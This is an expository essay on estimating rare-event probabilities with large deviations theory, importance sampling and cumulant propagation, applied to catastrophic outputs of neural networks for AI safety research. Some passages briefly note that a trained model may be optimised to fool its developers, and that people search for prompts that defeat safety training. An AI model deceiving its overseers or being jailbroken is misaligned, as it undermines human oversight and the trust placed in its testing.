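# Estimating rare events from partial models: what physics and engineering suggest for neural networks

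## Tail probabilities and three kinds of partial understanding

A tail probability is the probability of an event far from a system's typical behaviour, and it is usually too small to measure by counting occurrences. Physicists, chemists and engineers routinely work with such numbers. A chemist may want to know the rate of a reaction that a molecule undergoes once in many billions of vibrations, and a structural engineer may want to know the chance that a bridge fails within its design life. Neither knows the state of every atom or bolt, so they work from partial models. Large deviations theory, a branch of probability, describes how quickly the chance of an extreme average shrinks as a system gains more parts. In statistical mechanics, researchers steer simulations towards a rare event along a few coarse variables and then correct for the steering. Structural reliability analysis computes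 failure probabilities from simplified descriptions of loads and strengths.

AI safety researchers face the same kind of problem. A language model may behave well in every test its developer runs and still produce a seriously harmful output once in a billion uses. Nobody yet knows how to estimate that probability reliably for a large model, or how much of its inner workings we would have to understand first.

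### Neural networks and their two sources of chance

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The largest models have trillions of them. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to the sums (such as replacing every negative number with zero), and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time so that the outputs score better on some measure.

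A language model is a network that processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, its last layer computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole completion is the probability of its first token, times that of its second given the first, and so on. Anyone with the model can compute this exactly for any particular completion, but there are far too many possible completions to list.

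The randomness in a language model's output can come from how the model picks tokens or from how the prompt is chosen. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, fix the prompt and study the model's random choices of tokens. They ask, among other things, how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead draw the prompt at random from a distribution, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and always take the model's highest-scoring token. They ask how often one particular token comes next.

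Formally the two are one problem. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) makes the point that one can treat the random bits behind a model's choices as an extra piece of its input. In practice the difference matters a good deal. The probability of harm in use is an average over prompts:

P(harm) = Σ P(prompt) × P(harm, given that prompt)

A total of 10⁻⁹ could mean that every prompt carries a chance of one in a billion. It could also mean that one prompt in a billion produces the harm every time, and then no amount of rerunning an ordinary prompt would reveal it. The two factors also come from different places. The model itself determines the chance of harm on a given prompt, whereas the frequency of the prompt is a fact about users. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship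 advice, which one has to measure and cannot deduce from the weights. (The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, is the organisation behind much of the current work on this problem, Wu and Hilton's included.)

### What plain sampling costs

Plain sampling means running the system N times and reporting the fraction of runs in which the event occurred. Let p be the true probability. Each run contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, which has variance p(1 − p), so the average of N independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error, meaning the typical error as a fraction of the true value:

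relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small

Np is the expected number of events in N runs. Estimating p to within 10% takes about 100 events, or about 10¹¹ runs when p = 10⁻⁹.

Wu and Hilton ran each of their small models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to get reference values for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The formula gives a relative error of half a percent at 10⁻⁵, but nearly 50% at 10⁻⁹, where only about four events are expected.

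In far fewer than 1/p runs, the event will usually not occur at all, and Wu and Hilton note that this result can't be used to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. It does give an upper bound. If the true probability were 3/N, the chance of N clean runs in a row would be about 5%, so a developer with a billion clean tests can be fairly confident that p is below three in a billion, at least for inputs like the ones in the tests. Whether that is low enough depends on how much people use the model. A service that answers a billion requests a day would produce an event of probability 10⁻⁹ about once a day, which is why Dorman and colleagues expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent in deployment. Wu and Hilton worry more that inputs that are rare in testing could become common later, especially when people search for them deliberately, as they do when looking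 for prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

### Importance sampling

The standard remedy is to stop waiting for the event and make it happen more often, while keeping track of how much the odds have changed. Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution, the proposal, in which the event is common, and then reweights each draw to correct for the change. Write P(x) for the original probability of an outcome x and Q(x) for its probability under the proposal, and let 1(x) equal 1 if the event occurs in x and 0 if it does not. Then

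p = Σ P(x) · 1(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · 1(x)

The second sum is an average over draws from Q. We can therefore estimate p by taking N draws from Q, scoring each one P(x)/Q(x) if the event occurs and zero otherwise, and averaging the scores.

The second sum is the first with each term multiplied and divided by Q(x), which leaves the term unchanged wherever Q(x) is above zero. So the estimate is correct on average for any proposal that covers the event, meaning that it gives some probability to every outcome through which the event can occur, even if the proposal was a bad guess.

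A better proposal produces less scatter. The ideal proposal is the original distribution restricted to the event, Q(x) = P(x) · 1(x)/p. Every draw from it has a weight of exactly p, so a single draw gives the answer, but writing Q down requires already knowing p. Hilton describes the practical aim as making instances of the event more common in a representative way, and warns against proposals that concentrate on a tiny subset of them.

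Suppose an event can happen by two routes, each with probability 10⁻⁹, and the proposal samples one route in half of all draws and the other in only one of every ten million. About 999 times out of 1,000, a batch of 10,000 draws will miss the second route entirely. The estimate will then be about 10⁻⁹, half the true value, with a standard error of only 1%, which makes it look reliable. In the remaining case, a single draw from the second route has a weight of 10⁻² and raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁶. The average over many batches is the true value, 2 × 10⁻⁹, as the formula implies, but almost no single batch gives an estimate close to it.

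### Three kinds of partial understanding

People can mean quite different things when they say that physicists or engineers manage with a partial understanding, and a poor understanding causes different problems in each case.

Sometimes a *sufficient summary* of the parts determines the probability, and the remaining details don't matter. For example, the chance that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin give at least 600 heads is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. We can calculate this from the chance of heads on a single toss and the fact that the tosses are independent, without knowing how the coin tumbles through the air. Some researchers hope to find such summaries for neural networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) sets out a research agenda for adapting renormalisation, a physicist's method for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales, and adding guaranteed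 bounds on the influence of the fine detail it discards. The bounds are the valuable part because a detail that hardly matters on average may greatly affect the probability of a rare event.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which the summary omits information that can greatly change the estimate. In the example, an output counts as catastrophic only if it is too large in 20 respects at once, and for each of these one can find a feature, roughly a recognisable pattern in the activations, that causes it. If each feature is active on one input in 100 and the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. If they always switched on together, the probability would be 10⁻², even though the individual rates would be the same. The rates are a sufficient summary if the features are independent, but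 assuming independence without establishing it could make the estimate wrong by 38 orders of magnitude.

Importance sampling applies in a different situation, where we have an exact simulator of the system and use knowledge only to guide the sampling. In such a *guided simulation*, a chemist may have only a rough idea of which movements of a molecule lead to a reaction. The weights correct for errors in that idea, so the estimate is still right on average, but a poor idea requires more runs, possibly too many to be practical. Neural networks suit this approach unusually well because the network is its own exact simulator. For a language model on a fixed prompt, the P(x) in the weight is the product of token probabilities that the model computes anyway.

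Many convenient proposals have an unknown scaling factor. Dorman and colleagues, for instance, use exponential tilting, which multiplies the original distribution by e to the power of a constant times a chosen quantity. The result must then be rescaled to total 1, and they have to estimate the scaling factor from samples as well. Their method converges on the right answer as samples accumulate, which is a slightly weaker guarantee than being right on average at every sample size.

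Structural engineers commonly use a *trusted approximation*. They compute a failure probability as if an approximate model of loads and strengths were true, and rely on safety margins and accumulated experience to cover the model's errors. Tail probabilities are very sensitive to such errors. For example, when a quantity is Gaussian under the model and failure occurs six standard deviations from the mean, the computed failure probability is about 10⁻⁹. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger, the true probability is about 25 times higher. The same error raises the probability of exceeding one standard deviation only from 16% to 18%, which would be easy to miss in ordinary testing.

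Hilton reports a related problem in language models. The team first modelled the logits as Gaussian and found that a curve fitted to the bulk of the distribution did not capture its tails well. An engineer who knows from long experience roughly how wrong the formulas tend to be can allow a margin for the error. Nobody has a comparable record of how accurate past tail estimates for neural networks have been.

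### Access to detail and understanding of it

Ignorance about the weights of a network differs from ignorance about the molecules of a gas, because the network's microscopic details are fully accessible. A physicist cannot read off the positions of 10²³ molecules, and would not know how to interpret the list if they had it. Someone with a copy of a network can read every weight, record every activation, and rerun the same input a million times with a single number changed.

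This access brings surprisingly little understanding. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. At the other extreme of size, *Returning to ARC*, an essay by the organisation's executive director, calls the language model GPT-5.6 "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". Researchers learn how often that model solves a certain type of mathematics problem by running it and counting. The essay contrasts this with billiard balls and prime numbers, where researchers have eventually explained nearly every computational result that surprised them.

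Guided simulation relies on extensive access to a system but can work with only a modest understanding of it. A sufficient summary needs hardly any access because it leaves out the details, but knowing that those details can be ignored takes substantial theory. Physicists have the theory but lack the data, while researchers studying neural networks are closer to having the data without the theory.

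Understanding also need not be human. Hilton uses "explanation" to mean a formal object that an algorithm takes as input to make better estimates, whether or not any person understands it. In practice, it might be a decomposition of a matrix. The algorithm makes these estimates mechanistically, which means it deduces them from the network's weights and structure without running the network on sampled inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the idea as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC conjectures that wherever sampling works, some mechanistic method can do at least as well, and calls this the matching sampling principle. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives such a method for a simple type of network with random weights, but the method estimates the network's average output, not a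 tail probability.

ARC has a numerical standard for fully understanding a model, proposed in *AlgZoo*. It measures, in bits, how surprising the model's accuracy remains given the explanation, and adds the surprise of any unexpected steps within the explanation. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model.

"Without understanding all of a network's internal workings" can therefore describe two different hopes. One is that an algorithm has a complete explanation of the network, even though no human understands it. The other is that the estimate is good even though no person or algorithm has a complete explanation. Precedents from physics and engineering are mainly relevant to the second, because when a physicist uses a temperature in place of the individual molecules, the computer doesn't have the molecular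 detail either.

### The argument by analogy

Researchers often compare neural networks to physical systems. Princeton Engineering (2024) quotes Boris Hanin, who studies the mathematics of neural networks, as saying that one can describe their large-scale properties much as the ideal gas law describes those of gases. *Interpretability through two lenses* expresses a similar hope that billions of weights might reduce to a few variables, as the motion of gas molecules reduces to pressure and temperature. The essay *Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints* comes closest to using the comparison as an argument about safety. It objects to the demand that interpretability researchers prove a model safe from the bottom up, since nobody asks a bridge safety expert to model every particle. It adds that in many disordered physical systems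 one can ignore faraway details or replace them with a simple background, and that something similar may be true of networks.

The author labels the essay "half fever dream" and disclaims expertise in the physics, so it would be unfair to lean on it too hard. It is also about making AI safe through interpretability in general. None of these three sources claims that the comparison delivers tail probabilities. An argument that did so would need something like the following premises:

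1. Physicists and engineers estimate tail probabilities well from partial models.
2. Identifiable features of their systems make this possible.
3. Trained neural networks share those features.

If all of this is true, partial models should be enough for networks as well.

The record of success deserves a closer look than it usually gets. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ is hard to check by counting because the event is so rare, which is also why the estimate was needed. Researchers can at least test a simulation method on events just common enough for plain sampling to confirm the results, but engineers have no similar check for a one-off bridge.

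The claim about identifiable features makes the argument more than an observation that bridges and language models are both complicated. There are several candidate features. The system may have many parts that are individually weak and nearly independent. One route to the event may be much more likely than the others, or some measurable quantity may track progress towards it. Engineers may know the causes of failure and the conditions of use. Finally, in most physical systems, nothing has selected for failures that are hard to find.

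The most doubtful part is whether trained networks share these features. On the hopeful side, Jamie Simon and colleagues (2026) argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and their evidence includes simple mathematical laws that capture important macroscopic observables. *Returning to ARC* starts from the hypothesis that machine learning systems differ from other computational systems only in being more complex, so that good explanations of their behaviour exist. Its author thinks this very likely, but also thinks that finding the explanations is probably much harder than training the networks was.

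However, a law about a macroscopic observable may reveal little about tails. If the observable is an average over inputs, an event that occurs on one input in a billion barely moves it. The Alignment Research Center encounters the same difficulty in considering how an algorithm might learn to describe a network's activations. A feature that signals lethal actions could be informative about the probability of catastrophe but almost useless for modelling typical inputs. If the learning procedure scores its description on average fit, keeping that feature would barely improve the score.

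Training is the other obstacle. Unlike the parameters of nature, a model's parameters have been heavily optimised by gradient descent to look good to its developers and, as *A Mike's-Eye View* adds, quite possibly to fool them. ARC warns in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that even an exact calculation of how often a random network behaves catastrophically would be a terrible estimate for a trained one.

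These doubts are most serious for a sufficient summary, which assumes that the discarded details do not matter, and for a trusted approximation, whose margins come from experience with systems that were not produced by training. A guided simulation assumes much less about how the network was produced. As long as the proposal covers the event, its estimates are correct on average even if the network's weights follow no simple law. It is still unclear whether anyone can find a proposal good enough to give a usable answer in a practical number of runs.

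## Large deviations theory and what it needs to know about the parts

We can calculate the chance of at least 600 heads in 1,000 coin tosses if we know the chance of heads on one toss and that the tosses are independent. Large deviations theory extends this kind of calculation to systems with many parts in general. It also provides the clearest example of a sufficient summary, because mathematicians can prove which facts about the parts matter.

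The Swedish statistician Harald Cramér became interested in large deviations through the distribution of insurance claims, according to *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025). By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent claims is approximately Gaussian near its typical value, but an insurer goes bankrupt when the total is far above that value. In *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938), Cramér proved what mathematicians regard as the first large deviation result.

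### Cramér's theorem

Take n independent parts X₁, …, Xₙ with the same distribution and mean μ, and let Sₙ be their average. Cramér's theorem says that for any a above μ,

P(Sₙ ≥ a) ≈ e^(−n·I(a))

The function I, called the rate function, is zero at the mean and grows as a moves away from it. The sign ≈ here means only that −(1/n)·ln P approaches I(a) as n grows. Doubling the number of parts therefore roughly squares the probability, so that 10⁻⁸ becomes 10⁻¹⁶.

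To find I, start with the log moment generating function of a single part,

λ(k) = ln E[e^(kX)]

where E means the average over the part's distribution and k is any number. Expanding λ in powers of k gives μk + σ²k²/2 plus higher terms, where σ² is the variance. The coefficients are (up to standard numerical factors) the cumulants of the distribution, and for a Gaussian every cumulant after the variance is zero. The rate function is the Legendre transform of λ:

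I(a) = the largest value of ka − λ(k) over all k

One half of the theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Choose any k ≥ 0. The quantity e^(nk(Sₙ − a)) is at least 1 whenever Sₙ ≥ a, and it is positive the rest of the time, so its average is at least as large as the probability of the event:

P(Sₙ ≥ a) ≤ E[e^(nk(Sₙ − a))] = e^(−nka) · E[e^(k(X₁ + … + Xₙ))]

Because the parts are independent, the average of the product of the terms e^(kXᵢ) equals the product of their averages. The last factor is therefore E[e^(kX)] multiplied by itself n times, which is e^(nλ(k)), and

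P(Sₙ ≥ a) ≤ e^(−n[ka − λ(k)])

This is true for every k ≥ 0, so we can make the right-hand side as small as possible by choosing the k that maximises ka − λ(k). For a above the mean, that k is never negative, and the bound becomes P(Sₙ ≥ a) ≤ e^(−n·I(a)). This bound holds for every n, whereas the theorem only describes the limit of large n.

The other half shows that the event is not much rarer than this. *Large Deviations and Applications* (Dembo and Zeitouni, 1991) proves it by exponential tilting, which reweights each part's distribution by a factor of e^(kx), with k chosen so that the new mean is a. An average near a is then typical, and converting its probability back to the original distribution introduces a factor of about e^(−n·I(a)). The tilted distribution is also a good proposal for importance sampling.

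### Ninety heads in a hundred tosses

For a fair coin, count heads as 1 and tails as 0. Then λ(k) = ln((1 + e^k)/2), and calculus gives the best k as ln(a/(1 − a)). Substituting this in,

I(a) = ln 2 + a·ln a + (1 − a)·ln(1 − a)

For at least 90 heads in 100 tosses, a is 0.9, the best k is ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and I(0.9) ≈ 0.368. The exponential rate alone gives a probability estimate of e^(−36.8), or about 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶.

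We can check this by counting. About 1.9 × 10¹³ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences have 90 or more heads, so the exact probability is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The large deviations estimate is an upper bound, so we expect it to be too high, and it is by a factor of about seven. The theorem concerns only the logarithm of the probability, and the estimate's logarithm is within 5% of the exact value.

The Gaussian approximation is less accurate. The number of heads has mean 50 and standard deviation 5, so 90 heads is eight standard deviations above the mean. The Gaussian probability of a value at least that high is 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, about 40 times the true probability. The usual correction for whole-number counts, which starts the tail at 89.5, raises the estimate to about 90 times the true probability.

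Most of the factor of seven is easy to remove. Dembo and Zeitouni prove a refinement due to Bahadur and Rao, which for the coin is

P(Sₙ ≥ a) ≈ e^(−n·I(a)) / [(1 − e^(−k)) · √(2πn·λ″(k))]

where k is the best k from before and λ″ is the second derivative of λ. With λ″ = 0.09, this gives 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁷, about 1% too high. The correction uses only λ, so it doesn't require learning anything more about the coin.

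A Gaussian approximation can be accurate even when the probability is tiny. For at least 600 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, it gives 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the exact value is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A Gaussian has an exactly parabolic rate function, and 60% heads is near enough to 50% that the coin's rate function is still very close to a parabola. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (Touchette, 2008) explains that the theory's name calls a deviation "large" when the rate function there differs noticeably from its parabolic approximation, so that the central limit theorem gives no useful information.

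### What the tail depends on

The coin's mean and variance determine its typical behaviour but not its tail. Suppose instead that each part is an exponentially distributed waiting time with mean μ = ½. Its variance is ¼, the same as for a coin toss, so the Gaussian approximation is also the same. But its rate function, which Touchette derives, is different from the coin's and equals a/μ − 1 − ln(a/μ).

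| Chance that 100 parts total at least 90 | Coin tosses | Exponential waiting times |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance of one part | ½ and ¼ | ½ and ¼ |
| Gaussian approximation | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Exponential rate alone | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Exact value | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The exact probabilities differ by a factor of nearly two million. Ellis (1985), in *Introduction to Large Deviations*, describes the laws of large numbers and the central limit theorems as summaries of a random system in terms of a few parameters. Tails generally require a whole function, λ. But λ is still a very partial description of a part, because it depends only on the distribution of the part's values, not on what produces them.

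λ can be hard to estimate because it depends on the average of e^(kX), which gives enormous weight to large values of X. A value too rare to affect the mean of X can still affect λ. Varadhan (2008) opens *Large deviations* with this point: "a product of something big and something small can still be big". Estimating λ from samples of a single part can therefore bring back the original problem on a smaller scale, because the samples may miss rare values that affect the result.

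When an upper limit on the probability is enough, we can know less about the parts. Dembo and Zeitouni include two such limits, which underlie the inequalities of Hoeffding and Bennett. If we know only that each part lies between 0 and 1 and has mean ½, the coin is the worst case, and the chance that 100 parts average at least 0.9 is at most the coin's 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶. If we also know that the variance is 1/12, the limit falls to 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 meet both sets of conditions, and for them the exact probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵⁸.

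Both limits are correct, and neither can be improved without more information, because in each case some distribution fits the description and has exactly that rate. The first limit is enough to show that a failure is rarer than 10⁻⁹, but using it as an estimate of the actual probability would be wrong by over 40 orders of magnitude.

### Parts that influence one another

The derivation above used independence once, to turn the average of a product into a product of averages. The Gärtner–Ellis theorem, which Jürgen Gärtner proved in 1977 and Richard Ellis generalised in 1984, avoids that step by defining λ for the system as a whole. For any overall quantity Aₙ, let

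λ(k) = the limit of (1/n)·ln E[e^(nk·Aₙ)] as n grows

If this limit exists and is a smooth function of k (differentiable everywhere, in the simplest version), then the probability that Aₙ is near a shrinks like e^(−n·I(a)), where I is again the Legendre transform of λ. Aₙ need not be an average, and the parts may depend on one another. Working out λ is usually the hard part.

Touchette uses a chain of bits as an example, as do Burenev and colleagues. Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability overall, but differs from the previous bit with probability α. When α is ½, this is the fair coin again. For other values, λ(k) is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of a two-by-two matrix. The matrix's entries are the probabilities of going from each bit to the next, multiplied by e^k where the next bit is 1.

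The tail probability depends strongly on α. If each bit repeats the previous one three times out of four (α = ¼), long runs are common, and the rate at 90% ones is 0.132. For 100 bits, the exponential factor is then about 2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for independent bits. If each bit differs from the previous one three times out of four (α = ¾), the factor is about 10⁻³⁷. Examining the bits one at a time would not distinguish these three cases, because each bit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

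So the theory still works when the parts are dependent, but the summary has to describe the dependence. Here that adds only one number, α, because each bit depends directly on just the one before it. A system whose parts all influence one another in different ways could need a much longer summary.

### The least unlikely way

An average can reach an unusual value in many ways, and their probabilities differ enormously. If one way has a rate of 0.30 and another has a rate of 0.35, then with 1,000 parts the first is e⁵⁰ times more probable, and we can ignore the second. A rare event almost always happens in the most probable way it can, so its rate is the rate of that way alone. Large deviations theory uses this principle throughout.

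The contraction principle makes this exact. Suppose that we know the rate function I_A of a detailed quantity A and want the rate of a coarser quantity B = h(A). Then

I_B(b) = the smallest I_A(a) among all a with h(a) = b

For example, suppose that we roll many fair dice and their average is 5 instead of the usual 3.5. The detailed quantity is the fraction of dice showing each face. Sanov's theorem gives its rate as the relative entropy, Σ lⱼ·ln(lⱼ/pⱼ), where lⱼ is the observed fraction of face j and pⱼ is its probability, here 1/6. (Burenev and colleagues note that Boltzmann did the same calculation for the energies of gas particles 80 years before Sanov.) If every die shows five, the rate is ln 6 ≈ 1.79 per die. The lowest rate for an average of 5 is only 0.42, which occurs when about 48% of the dice show six, 25% show five, 14% show four, and so on down to 2% showing one.

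These fractions are the fair die's distribution after exponential tilting. Burenev and colleagues explain that, for independent parts in general, if we keep only the runs in which a rare average occurred, the parts look approximately like independent draws from the tilted distribution. For example, a hundred coin tosses that happen to give 90 heads look like tosses of a coin with a 90% chance of heads. The theory therefore describes how a rare event happens as well as how often it happens.

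A "way" here is a large class of outcomes, and its probability depends on how many outcomes it contains. Every sequence of 100 tosses has the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, including the one with 100 heads. Ninety heads is far more likely than a hundred because about 1.7 × 10¹³ sequences have exactly 90 heads and only one has 100. Treating the probability of the single most probable bad outcome as the answer would therefore be a mistake.

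Whether one route dominates also depends on how many parts there are. With only 20 parts, the route with rate 0.35 would still contribute over a quarter of the total probability. A huge number of minor routes could also matter together, even if each one is negligible.

### Small noise and barriers

The same reasoning applies to a system with few parts and weak random noise, where the weakness of the noise takes the place of n. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed this branch of the theory. A simple example is a ball in a landscape of valleys, where U(x) is the height at position x. Without noise, the ball slides to the bottom of its valley and stays there, but weak noise of variance ε per unit time occasionally pushes it into the next valley.

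Varadhan gives the rate for the ball to follow a particular path f(t). The probability is about e^(−H/ε), where

H = ½ ∫ |f′(t) + ∇U(f(t))|² dt

and ∇U is the slope of the landscape. A ball sliding freely has f′ = −∇U, so H is zero and the path needs no help from the noise. To find the cheapest way up, rewrite the integrand as

|f′ + ∇U|² = |f′ − ∇U|² + 4f′·∇U

The integral of f′·∇U along the path is just the height climbed, ΔU, whatever the route. The last term therefore contributes 2ΔU to H. The other term cannot be negative, and it vanishes when f′ = ∇U, which means that the ball climbs along the exact reverse of the path it would take sliding down. The smallest possible H is 2ΔU, and the rate of escape is proportional to

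e^(−2ΔU/ε)

The ball is most likely to leave the valley over the lowest pass. It tries every route at random, but the inefficient ones succeed far less often. Varadhan describes someone who waits in the deeper valley and traces the ball's history back after it arrives. To that person, the ball seems to have come straight over the pass, as if guided.

In a molecule at temperature T, the noise is thermal and ε equals 2k_B·T, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The formula then becomes e^(−ΔU/(k_B·T)), the form used in chemistry. To this level of accuracy, the only feature of the landscape that affects the escape rate is the height of the lowest barrier, so the estimate depends on having found that barrier. If the lowest known barrier is 20 in units of k_B·T, the exponential factor is 2 × 10⁻⁹. An undiscovered route with a barrier of 16 would make escape about 55 times more frequent. For molecules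 with thousands of atoms, finding the route over the barrier largely requires simulation.

### Heavy tails and the single large jump

All of this assumes that λ(k) is finite for some k above zero. The assumption fails if the probability of a value above x falls like a power of x, because e^(kx) eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, making E[e^(kX)] infinite for every positive k. The upper bound can then use only k = 0, which shows only that the probability is at most 1. Touchette shows that for parts with power-law tails in both directions, the rate function is zero everywhere, even when the variance is finite and the central limit theorem holds.

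This is because the event now happens in a different way. Suppose that each part exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. Each part then has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, so the total of 100 parts has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of about 9. A total of 300 is 17 standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian approximation puts its probability at around 10⁻⁶⁷.

But one part can supply the missing 150 alone. Any given part does so with probability 1/150³, and there are 100 parts, so the chance that at least one does is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 62 orders of magnitude higher than the Gaussian estimate. As the number of parts n grows, with the required average held fixed, this probability falls only as 1/n², far more slowly than any exponential.

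Here a single large jump causes the event while the other parts behave as usual, whereas with coins many tosses each contribute a little to the excess. We therefore need to know how often one part takes an extreme value, and the bulk of the distribution is almost irrelevant.

This can matter even when a distribution isn't strictly heavy-tailed. Suppose 100 parts are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, except that once in a million draws a part equals 30. The exception raises the chance of a total above 60 from 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, and nearly all of that chance comes from runs in which one part equals 30. Yet it changes the variance by less than 0.1%, and 10,000 samples from a part would have a 99% chance of missing it. Cramér's theorem still applies because λ is finite, but a λ fitted to the samples would be wrong at the values that determine the chance of such a large total.

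### Shared causes and phase transitions

The Gärtner–Ellis theorem also fails when the dependence between parts is so strong that the system has more than one typical state. Touchette gives an example due to Dmitry Ioffe, in which a single random number Y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, is added to the average of n independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The result settles near +1 or −1. An outcome near 0 requires the average of the Gaussians to cancel Y, and the rate for this cancellation is ½. With 100 parts, the exponential factor is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²².

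The Legendre transform gives a rate of zero at the same point, which would mean that results near 0 are not exponentially rare. The true rate function has two valleys with a hill between them, and a Legendre transform cannot reproduce that shape because it is always convex. The function λ(k) = |k| + k²/2 gives a warning of this, because it has a corner at k = 0 and so violates the theorem's smoothness condition. Someone who computed λ numerically at a few points could easily miss the corner.

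Physicists encounter systems with several typical states at phase transitions. A magnet below its critical temperature can settle with most of its atoms pointing up or most pointing down, because each atom tends to align with its neighbours. Large deviation principles can still hold in such cases, as Touchette stresses, and the limitation is in using the Legendre transform to find the rate. One remedy, which works for Ioffe's example, requires knowing what the states are, so that each can be treated separately and the results combined.

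A rare shared cause can account for most of the probability of an extreme outcome. Suppose one coin in a billion has heads on both sides and the rest are fair. If we pick a coin at random and toss it 100 times, the chance of at least 90% heads is about 10⁻⁹, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for a coin known to be fair. More tosses would not reduce the chance below 10⁻⁹, because they all use the same coin.

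### How errors grow

Even when the theory applies, the rate has to be accurate. If the estimated rate is wrong by d, the estimated probability is wrong by a factor of e^(nd). Suppose that a coin we think is fair actually gives heads 51% of the time. The rate at 90% heads is then 0.352 instead of 0.368. This makes the event about five times more likely than we thought for 100 tosses, and seven million times more likely for 1,000. Telling such a coin from a fair one with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 tosses.

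An approximation can cause the same trouble even when every measured number is right. At 60% heads, the Gaussian rate is 0.0200 and the true rate is 0.0201. The difference hardly mattered for 1,000 tosses, but for 100,000 it makes the exponential factor nearly 800,000 times too large.

The problem is often less severe than in these examples, where the probabilities become extremely small as n grows. In practice, people usually care about a particular level of risk. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to an exponent n·I of 20.7, whatever the number of parts, and a 10% error in that exponent changes the probability by a factor of eight. Many safety decisions could tolerate that, but it is hard to know that the error is only 10%, because a missed jump, a missed pass or a shared cause can make the true exponent entirely different.

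## Whether a network's activations add up like many weak parts

Cramér's theorem is about averages of many independent parts, and a neural network consists largely of sums. Each of these sums has 256 terms if the layer below has 256 neurons (positions in its list of activations). If every term is small and the terms are nearly independent, a short summary of them should determine the distribution of the sum, perhaps including its tails. If a few terms dominate or many vary together, the summary can miss most of the tail probability, as in the earlier examples of the single large jump and the two-headed coin.

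Wide networks with random weights nearly meet both conditions. They do nothing useful, but they are worth studying because every trained network starts with random weights and because mathematicians can prove things about them.

### Sums with random weights

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, researchers at ARC study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of weighted sums, each followed by a simple function called the activation function. They use Gaussian noise as input and draw each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where the width n is the number of neurons per layer. At width 256, a typical weight is about 0.09, so no single activation has much influence on a sum.

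Cumulants measure how close such a sum is to a Gaussian. If the activations x₁, …, xₙ are independent, the r-th cumulant of w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is the sum of each wⱼʳ times the r-th cumulant of xⱼ. The variance is a sum of n positive terms of size about 1/n, so it stays the same size however wide the network is. The third cumulant is a sum of n terms of size about 1/n^(3/2), which partly cancel because their signs are random, leaving a total of about 1/n. The fourth cumulant is also about 1/n. As the network gets wider, the cumulants beyond the variance shrink toward zero and the sum approaches a Gaussian. Activations in later layers are not exactly independent, but the researchers prove that the higher cumulants still shrink in this way when the activation function is a polynomial.

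A small cumulant can still matter in the tail. A sum with a skewness of 0.02 (skewness is the third cumulant measured in standard deviations) would look Gaussian in almost any test of its typical values. But that skewness raises the probability of exceeding three standard deviations by about 9% and roughly doubles the probability of exceeding six.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 as a way to calculate these summaries without running the network on any input. The algorithm starts from the cumulants of the input distribution and works out those of each layer from those of the layer below. A simple version tracks only means and covariances:

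1. Start with the input. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance between different inputs is 0.
2. Apply the weights. If the activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and W is the matrix of weights, the sums have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply the activation function as if the sums were jointly Gaussian. A one-dimensional integral gives the new mean and variance of each neuron. For two different neurons, multiply their covariance by the average slope of the function at each of them.
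4. Repeat the last two steps for each layer, and read off the mean of the output.

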